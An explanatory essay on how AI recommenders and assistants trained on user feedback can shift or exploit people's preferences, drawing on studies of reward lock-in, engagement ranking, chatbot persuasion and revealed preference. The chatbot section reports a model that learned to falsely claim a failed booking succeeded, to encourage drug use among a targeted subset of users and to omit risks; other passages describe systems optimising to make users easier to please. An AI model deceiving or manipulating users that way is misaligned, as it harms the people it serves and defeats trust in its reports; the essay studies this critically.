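Suppose the system maximises the total reward that Bob feels at the time. The first push gives −100, because he still has his original standards. Each later push gives 100, because he is now a believer. Over H rounds, always pushing gives 100H − 200 and doing nothing gives 10H. With two rounds, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three, they are 100 and 30, so the system always pushes, as it does for any larger H.

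Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-run clicks do something similar, since each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. Treating Bob's state of mind as part of the ordinary state and using a single reward function does not by itself avoid the problem. The most natural such function scores each action by his state of mind at the time, which leads to the same policy.

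A defender of that policy could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a believer, since one bad round leads to many good ones. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding up rewards over time and comparing the feelings of two different Bobs, both of which are controversial. The two Bobs could also exaggerate. If the original Bob reported −100,000 instead of −100 to protect himself, the believer could raise his own numbers in response, and so on without end. These objections don't prove the defender wrong, but they mean the defender is assuming that Bob is better off rather than deriving it from his rewards.

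### Locking in the first preferences

One remedy is to judge outcomes by the person's initial preferences, so that the system gains nothing by replacing them with ones that are easier to satisfy. Developers come close to this when they learn a reward model once and then train a system to maximise it. The remedy works for the original Bob, and the system does nothing.

But suppose Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to show him conspiracy theories for ever. If he lost interest on his own, the system would push him back, because the believer it learned from wanted that too. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will still want conspiracy theories.

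Serving the initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet but finds he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it learned from the earlier Derek, who would have approved.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated lock-in across a society of 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. The values that best suit the society keep changing. At each step, a person's values move a fraction w of the way towards those best values and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture of that person. They also move towards the neighbours' values and fluctuate a little at random. The assistant's picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards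 the person's current values, so it is always somewhat out of date.

If the best values drift at a constant speed v, a person without neighbours ends up trailing them by

v × (α + λ) / (λw)

The main simulations set α and λ to 0.1 and w to 0.05. The formula then gives a lag of 40v, compared with 20v if the assistant had no influence. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce the lag to 24v.

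The person may not notice the assistant's effect. The gap between the person's values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/λ, regardless of the assistant's influence. People in the model use the assistant less only when it misjudges their values, so they keep relying on an assistant that slows changes in those values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In their simulations, groups with more influential assistants also took longer to recover from a sudden change in norms. If the norms depend on what people value, the assistants also slow changes in the norms.

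These results depend heavily on the main model's assumptions that assistants can only pull people towards their past and that adapting to current conditions is good. The researchers accept, however, that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary. They propose weakening an assistant's influence when its user's values have fallen far behind current conditions. This would require information about which values suit the new conditions, and a record of what the user used to want doesn't contain it.

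### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose preferences the system should satisfy. The third column of the table assumes that Bob starts with his original standards and that, except under myopic reward, the system plans at least three rounds ahead.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | Pushes Bob? | What goes wrong |
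|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Yes | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | No | It can't aim for improvements on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
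| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | No | It may leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | No | The system is less capable and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version may still change the person |
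| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | No | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

The "UD" in the last row stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy passes this test if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. Bob's original self rates every push below doing nothing, so no policy that pushes him can pass.

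Natural shifts reward fails for Derek, though it may look like a good compromise because it lets people change in their own way. It judges the assistant's actions by the preferences he would have had without the assistant. He would never have become a poet, so he would have kept his ambition, and the reward would still favour pushing him into poetry.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, so they show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. But Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and exactly how its actions would change them, so more data about Bob wouldn't settle which of his reward functions to serve. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably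 without having settled this question.

### How far ahead the system plans

A system's planning horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps to carry out. It also leaves more time for influence to become worthwhile, as it does in Bob's third round and on Nora's twentieth evening.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person's preferences can change only once, the change is permanent, and the result of every action is certain. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average the system could achieve without it, then maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always favours causing the change.

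However, a short horizon can leave out the later harm of influencing people. Clickbait gets more clicks today but leaves readers disillusioned, so they enjoy later recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait to anyone who still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead can account for the loss of trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

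An ordinary contextual bandit maximises only the next response. It would not spend ten evenings showing Nora reality shows to make her like them, because on the first evening she is 60% likely to play a comedy and only 30% likely to play a reality show. It therefore has less incentive to change her tastes than a system that plans ahead, but it may still change them. If people grow fonder of whatever they watch, a bandit that shows Nora comedies because she slightly prefers them will strengthen that preference. If it happens to show her enough reality shows while exploring, she will start to play them more often, and the bandit will then show her more of them.

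It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose the company tries several bandits for three months each and keeps the one with the most plays. None of the bandits plans ahead, but the company's choice favours any bandit that happened to shift people's tastes in a way that increased plays.

For this reason, Carroll and colleagues define influence by its effect, whether or not the system planned it. They compare how the person's reward function develops with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy under it changes that development, even as a side effect. However, it isn't always clear what "doing nothing" would mean, since a streaming service, for example, has to put something on the front page.

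### Penalising shifts in simulated recommenders

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a possible remedy on simulated people. They represented each person's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near the same point. The simulated people chose items by the logit formula, and their tastes gradually moved towards those they expected the recommender to satisfy. In some parts of the circle people chose less randomly, which made them easier to please, so moving them there could improve the recommender's results.

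The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long run. A third also optimised for the long run, but its reward included two further scores for the items people chose: how much they would have valued those items with their initial tastes, and how much they would have valued them with the "natural" tastes they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random.

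| Total value of the chosen items, judged by | Next step only | Long run | Long run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-run engagement scored highest when judged by people's tastes at the time, but the items it got them to choose had slightly negative value by their initial tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted people's tastes in the same direction, but by less.

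The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers consider this reduction slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalised recommender was bound to do well in the last two rows because the researchers had trained it on those scores. The table therefore shows that a recommender can avoid shifts that its designers penalise, but not that they penalised the right ones. It is debatable whether the tastes people would develop from random films should be called natural.

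Real companies can't see people's tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change under a new recommender. A penalised recommender trained with this model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated people, totalling 15.52 across the three scores compared with 16.05. But the researchers had to specify how tastes lead to choices, and they warn that this will be hard to do for real people.

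### Experiments with chatbots

Training language models on users' ratings gives them a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs.

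In one test, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Most of this exploited weaknesses the users already had, so it isn't evidence that the model changed their preferences. The closest case involved users who were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. The model gave only one or two replies in each conversation, so a short horizon didn't prevent manipulation.

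Experiments with real people have measured beliefs more often than tastes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. The model could shift their beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against, and reported more trust in AI. A system trained on these ratings would have learned to mislead people, much as Bob's did. But later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

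The best evidence on slow, hidden influence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

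| | Change in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A chatbot can't force anyone into an open conversation, so the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. Such experiments find large effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that this persuasive power hasn't shown up outside studies.

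The eight-week result is reassuring about covert political argument but weak evidence about Nora's case, because it measured views on a policy rather than tastes. The chatbot also followed an instruction to persuade, whereas a recommender can learn by trial and error what works on each person. And the chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, which may not have happened often, while a streaming service influences what Nora sees every time she opens it.

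### Influence that people welcome

People often want help changing their own preferences. A good music teacher leaves pupils enjoying pieces that once bored them, and someone who hires a personal trainer hopes to start liking exercise. A system that avoided all influence would be useless for teaching or therapy.

Carroll and colleagues raise this objection themselves with the example of Diana, who is lying on the sofa looking at her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has some energy, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she would want to be nudged even when she is tired again.

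These rewards are exactly the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A rule based only on the rewards must treat the two cases the same way. Under ParetoUD the system influences neither person, and under real-time reward it influences both. To tell welcome influence from manipulation, a system needs information that these reward functions don't contain.

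A system could ask people how they want their preferences to change. Nora might be happy for the service to teach her to enjoy opera but not to get her hooked on reality shows. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in preferences as well as actions, which the reward functions in their own model can't do explicitly. This would distinguish Bob from Diana if Diana, even when tired, wanted to become someone who likes exercise. But a system might change these wishes too, and people can have second thoughts about them.

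Another proposal is to judge influence by how it works. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. By this test, a chatbot that convinces someone with false claims about a conspiracy is manipulating them, however much they enjoy the conversation.

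A related test is whether a system still influences people after they are told what it is designed to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this in an experiment on 60 British policy issues. Before the conversation, one group saw a notice that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, along with its exact instructions. The chatbot was less persuasive with this group than with people who weren't told, by an estimated 2 points or more on all 60 issues. A simple label had little effect.

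Influence that works only in secret is suspect. A music teacher, by contrast, can tell pupils on the first day that the lessons are meant to change what they like. Influence that only loses some force when people know about it isn't necessarily manipulative, since people may also discount good arguments from anyone who admits to having an aim.

Simon's distinction is hard to apply to a recommender. A service that fills Nora's front page with reality shows gives her no reasons she could inspect, but it doesn't tell her anything false. Openness is easier to apply, because the service could tell her that ten evenings of reality shows would probably change what she likes and ask whether she wants that.

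## Do people's choices show what they want on reflection?

Nora might tell the service that she doesn't want to get hooked on reality shows, then watch one every night. A utility function fitted to her viewing would rank reality shows first and predict well what she watches next. Showing that the shows are good for her, or that she would endorse watching them if she thought it over, would require different evidence.

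Afriat's theorem supports only the claim that a utility function can describe a shopper's purchases when they are consistent. Its proof doesn't address the further claim that the purchases were good for the shopper. Economists often make both claims at once, as when they use estimated demand to calculate consumers' gains and losses from a merger.

### Promises and the last apple

The economist Amartya Sen criticised this double use in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists expect a single ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe her actual choices. He says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

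Sen's argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives (Peter and Schmid, 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). Suppose Nora gives up a comedy because her flatmate wants to see a documentary. If cheering up her flatmate makes Nora happier too, she acts from sympathy, and her choice still serves her own welfare. If she would have enjoyed the comedy more but had promised her flatmate the choice of film, she acts from commitment, and she knowingly chooses the evening that is worse for her. Her viewing record is the same in both cases, and an assistant that took it as evidence of her tastes would offer her more documentaries when she is alone.

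Social rules can even make sensible choices look inconsistent. A dinner guest takes nothing if one apple is left in the basket, because taking the last one would be rude, but she takes an apple if there are two. Adding the second apple changes her choice between the first apple and nothing, which violates the weak axiom. It also violates regularity, so no random utility model, however noisy, fits her choices. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

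A utility function can still fit these choices if the analyst treats "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. But the analyst has to know about the rule to see that this difference matters and that, say, the colour of the basket doesn't. If every difference counts, any record of choices is consistent with some utility function, which was also the weakness of Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes.

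Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that preferences can also depend on who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may refuse to rush for the most comfortable chair but be delighted if the host leads her to it. An assistant that learned from the chairs she picks for herself would choose a less comfortable one for her.

### What she thought she was choosing

Choices also depend on beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, retells the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes from this that Sam likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi will predict her later choices badly.

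The models of false belief described earlier treat this as a practical difficulty and estimate beliefs along with preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman goes further in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), where he argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. If preferences were simply patterns in choice, we could learn Sam's preferences from her choices alone, and we can't. The problem is especially clear in games, where a player's best move depends on what she expects the others to do. The poker player who matched her opponent's bet could have wanted to win or to lose.

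Defenders of revealed preference reply that economists use "preference" in a narrow sense. Saying that Sam prefers one thing to another means only that she would choose it in certain circumstances, whatever her motives. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need some information about beliefs to describe the options, so they would describe Sam as choosing "what she took to be avocado cream". Even then, a preference can still be a pattern in behaviour.

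Another objection is that a preference in the narrow sense can't explain anything, because "she ordered the falafel because she prefers it" would mean only that she ordered it because she orders it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by showing that many separate facts fit one pattern, without naming a cause. Beck doubts that economists need the narrow sense. Its main attraction is that economists mostly have data on choices, and the narrow sense lets them get from choices to preferences without a further inference. Beck replies that this is little help if the resulting preferences can't explain or predict what people do. The narrow sense also avoids commitment to any particular theory of how the brain makes decisions, but economists can avoid that equally well by treating preferences as mental states defined by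 their causes and effects.

Even if the defenders are right, their reply doesn't help an assistant. If a preference is only a pattern in Nora's choices, a shop can use it to forecast sales, but we have no reason yet to think that continuing the pattern would be good for her.

### Why a longer session can be worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host. A guest has almost emptied the bowl of crisps in front of her. The host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though she is hoping that someone will take it away.

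Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose Nora is watching short clips. While her reflective self is interested, a clip is worth v to her on average. After each clip, her interest continues with probability q, and once it ends, further clips are worth nothing. With every clip she also gives up W, the value of whatever she would have done instead. But each clip has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, and then she watches the next one, whatever her reflective self wants.

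Her session therefore has two parts. Until her reflective self has had enough, she watches 1/(1 − q) clips on average and gains v − W from each. She then carries on for as long as the clips keep catching her impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) clips on average and costs her W each time. Adding the two parts gives

value to Nora = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

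A higher p makes the session longer and the value lower. Her reflective self foresees this, and she doesn't open the app if the value would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the averages are as follows.

| Chance that a clip catches her impulsive self | Clips watched | Value to Nora |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the session has some value to her, the company can lengthen it by making the clips slightly harder to resist. A company that adjusts p to get the longest session will therefore keep doing so until the session's value to her falls to zero. If it makes the clips any harder to resist after that, she quits altogether, just after her most active period.

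The company could also have lengthened the session by making the clips better. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.9, Nora again watches ten clips, but now they are worth 10 to her. The company can't tell these two cases apart from the length of the session, because it is the same in both.

More gripping clips are often more enjoyable too. If each clip is worth 2 + 0.8p, a session's value to Nora rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Her longest session, about 13.6 clips, occurs when p is about 0.9 and is worth nothing to her. Viewing time goes from being a good guide to her interests to a bad one at a point the company can't see.

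The company in this model wants only to make users happy, but it fails because it treats time spent as a sign of happiness. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. They also assume that users foresee their own weakness. A naive user, like the diner at the doughnut shop, would keep opening the app even when it left her worse off.

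### Comparing what people click with what they say

Before Twitter became X, it ranked tweets by predicting which ones each user would engage with, for example by replying or lingering on them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted the tweets this ranking selected. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

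| | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| The tweet expressed anger | +0.47 |
| The tweet expressed hostility to the reader's political opponents or the author's | +0.24 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people would say they wanted. But participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement generally gives people tweets they don't want. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users. They also judged tweets one at a time in a survey, which may make people more thoughtful than they are when scrolling.

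*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a similar gap for news among young adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them more. The final sample was only 20 Americans aged 18 to 24, and the researchers had excluded people who showed no gap, so the experiment can't show how common the gap is. The participants' written comments are more informative. One wrote that they had liked a single conspiracy post and were then shown many similar ones.

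In a larger study, *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) used a mobile news app's records from January to June 2026 to compare the categories that 698 users had listed as interests with the ones they clicked. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. When Park shuffled the lists so that each user had somebody else's, the figure was still 62%, because many people both list and click on the popular categories.

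Park also measured the overlap between each user's stated categories and up to three of the categories they clicked most:

overlap = categories in both lists / categories in either list

The average overlap was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists. It is low partly because of how overlap is calculated. Someone who lists eight interests and clicks mostly on three of them has followed her stated interests perfectly, but her overlap is only 3/8, or 0.375. Sparse click records also lower the average, which was 0.30 among users with at least five clicks.

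A mismatch in these records also doesn't have to mean that people clicked on impulse against their considered preferences. About 65% of the clicks came from headline sections, so the clicks partly reflect which stories the app made prominent. The app also kept only the latest version of each user's list of interests, and ticking that list once in a settings menu may involve no more reflection than clicking on a story.

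### Asking people

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what people said they wanted. Each user had judged about 20 tweets, and the researchers built a new feed from the ten that the user rated highest. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement ranking. But it also agreed with the user more, because almost all of the fall in partisan content came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

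The pool of tweets was small, and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. In follow-up interviews for the news experiment, participants put together feeds with about as much political variety as a feed ranked by engagement. But they built these feeds for an imagined person, and someone may think other people should see both sides without wanting to see both herself.

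Asking people what they want also has practical limits, since their answers can depend on how the question is worded. People also rarely use the controls that platforms already offer. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to solve this by putting questions inside the feed. Their browser extension works with YouTube Shorts. If a user watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, for example, it may ask whether she wants to avoid such clips in future. It then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommendations.

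In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or update the feed.

| | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to stated preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching what the user asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

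One person in the comparison group forgot that the system existed. The gap in matching videos is large for such a small trial, but it's unclear how much of it came from reflection. Compass updated the feed automatically, and its advantage was there from the start and didn't grow as people refined their preferences. Compass also didn't significantly change how much people saw of the things they had asked to avoid.

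Most of the preferences were about topics, such as restaurants in New York, and few were about how long people wanted to watch. In terms of the two selves, Compass may have made the clips more valuable to users without making it easier to stop watching. A system that suggests preferences can also influence which ones people adopt.

### Counting only the choices that agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that uses choices without deciding which self is the real one. The rule counts option x as better for a person than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the wording, time of day or other features of the setting. If she chooses x in some settings and y in others when both are available, the rule ranks neither above the other.

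Suppose the most a shopper would pay for a bottle of wine varies from $5 to $30, depending on which price she has just heard. Under the rule, buying the bottle for $4 is better for her than keeping the money, and buying it for $31 is worse. At $20 her choices conflict, so the rule doesn't determine which is better.

The resulting ranking can't contain a cycle. Suppose tea were better than coffee, coffee better than juice, and juice better than tea. If a café offered her all three, she would have to choose a drink she never chooses when one of the others is available, which is impossible. So any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats.

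The more people's choices vary with the setting, the less an assistant can learn from the rule. Consistent choices aren't necessarily wise, either. If Sam always mistakes wasabi for avocado cream, she will choose the wasabi every time, and the rule will count it as better for her than what she turned down. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. That seems right for Sam, but the evidence has to come from something other than her choices.

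Many behavioural economists go further and try to work out what someone would choose if she made no mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would be visible if psychology didn't interfere. Suppose someone takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, she may still feel more like eating whatever is at the front, which isn't an error of reasoning. Correcting her mistakes would then still leave two rankings of cake and fruit, one for each layout.

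The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Sam would obviously have left the wasabi alone if she had known what it was, so we can recover her preference by correcting a false belief. It is much less obvious that the wine shopper has a true price, since she may have settled on one only when someone asked. The objection also applies to the two-selves model, in which the reflective self always knows what a clip is worth.

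### When neither option is better

Even a careful person may have no ranking of some options. Sen notes that people often have to choose before they have finished judging, so a choice may show only that they ran out of time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that someone who must choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a machine that assumes she can. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the machine will treat the reversal as a mistake. People who compare chatbots' answers are often in this position, because the usual procedure doesn't let them say that neither is better.

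Being unable to compare two options is different from liking them equally. Suppose Nora cares about how funny a film is and how much she learns from it, but can't say how much of one she would give up for more of the other. She ranks one film above another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in at least one.

| | Funny | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 3 | 1 |
| Slightly funnier comedy | 3.1 | 1 |
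| Documentary | 1 | 3 |

For a viewer choosing a film, a slightly funnier comedy may be better than a less funny one, while neither is better or worse than a documentary. Giving each film a single utility number cannot represent this, because if the less funny comedy and the documentary had the same number, the funnier comedy would have to rank above the documentary. A logit model fitted to her choices might give the less funny comedy and the documentary equal utilities because she picks each half the time. An assistant that maximised the fitted utility would then choose the funnier comedy for her every time, because its utility is a tenth of a point higher.

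Tan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with several numbers or with ranges. They also suggest studying how people weigh values against each other when they have to, since some people do so in some situations and refuse in others. The drawback is that several numbers often don't determine what an assistant should do, so it must ask or fall back on some other rule.

### Standards instead of preferences

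Incomparable values are one part of Tan and colleagues' case against making preferences the target for AI. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, which a utility function leaves out. Preferences also change and conflict across settings, so it is unclear what serving them would mean. And rational choice theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from cruel ones, as long as they are consistent.

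They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role. A narrow system would follow the standards for its task, and a general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant would still pay attention to the person's preferences, but satisfying them would not be its only aim. For example, a maths tutor shouldn't hand over the answer every time a student wants it. Learning a reward function would still suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, as drivers do with time and distance.

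This would help with several of the earlier cases. A good host offers the comfortable chair to a guest who wouldn't take it without being asked, and doesn't refill the crisps just because the bowl is empty. The host can do both without a complete ranking of everything the guest might want.

Somebody still has to decide what a good assistant does. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards, which they expect to differ between systems. They prefer this to adding up everyone's preferences, which they think ignores deep disagreements about values. But agreement is hardest to reach where values differ deeply, and the people with the most to lose may have the least power in the negotiation. Standards can also become paternalistic. If the people who write them think documentaries are better for people than comedies, Nora may find comedies harder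 to get.

The studies of social media already contain small examples of this. In the news experiment, the researchers judged the quality of posts mainly by published ratings of their sources, which some readers would dispute. Milli and colleagues tested a version of their feed that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility to political opponents. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. The change seems reasonable, but it came from the researchers' view of what a feed should be like, and the users hadn't asked for it.

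Learning from preferences also requires such decisions. Someone has to choose whether clicks or survey answers count, and which of a person's choices to discard as mistakes. Written standards at least let people see those decisions and argue with them, but they still leave a lot of room for interpretation. Nora and the streaming service might agree that a recommender should respect a viewer's time, but to Nora this means stopping after one film, while to the service it means starting the next film so she doesn't have to look for it.
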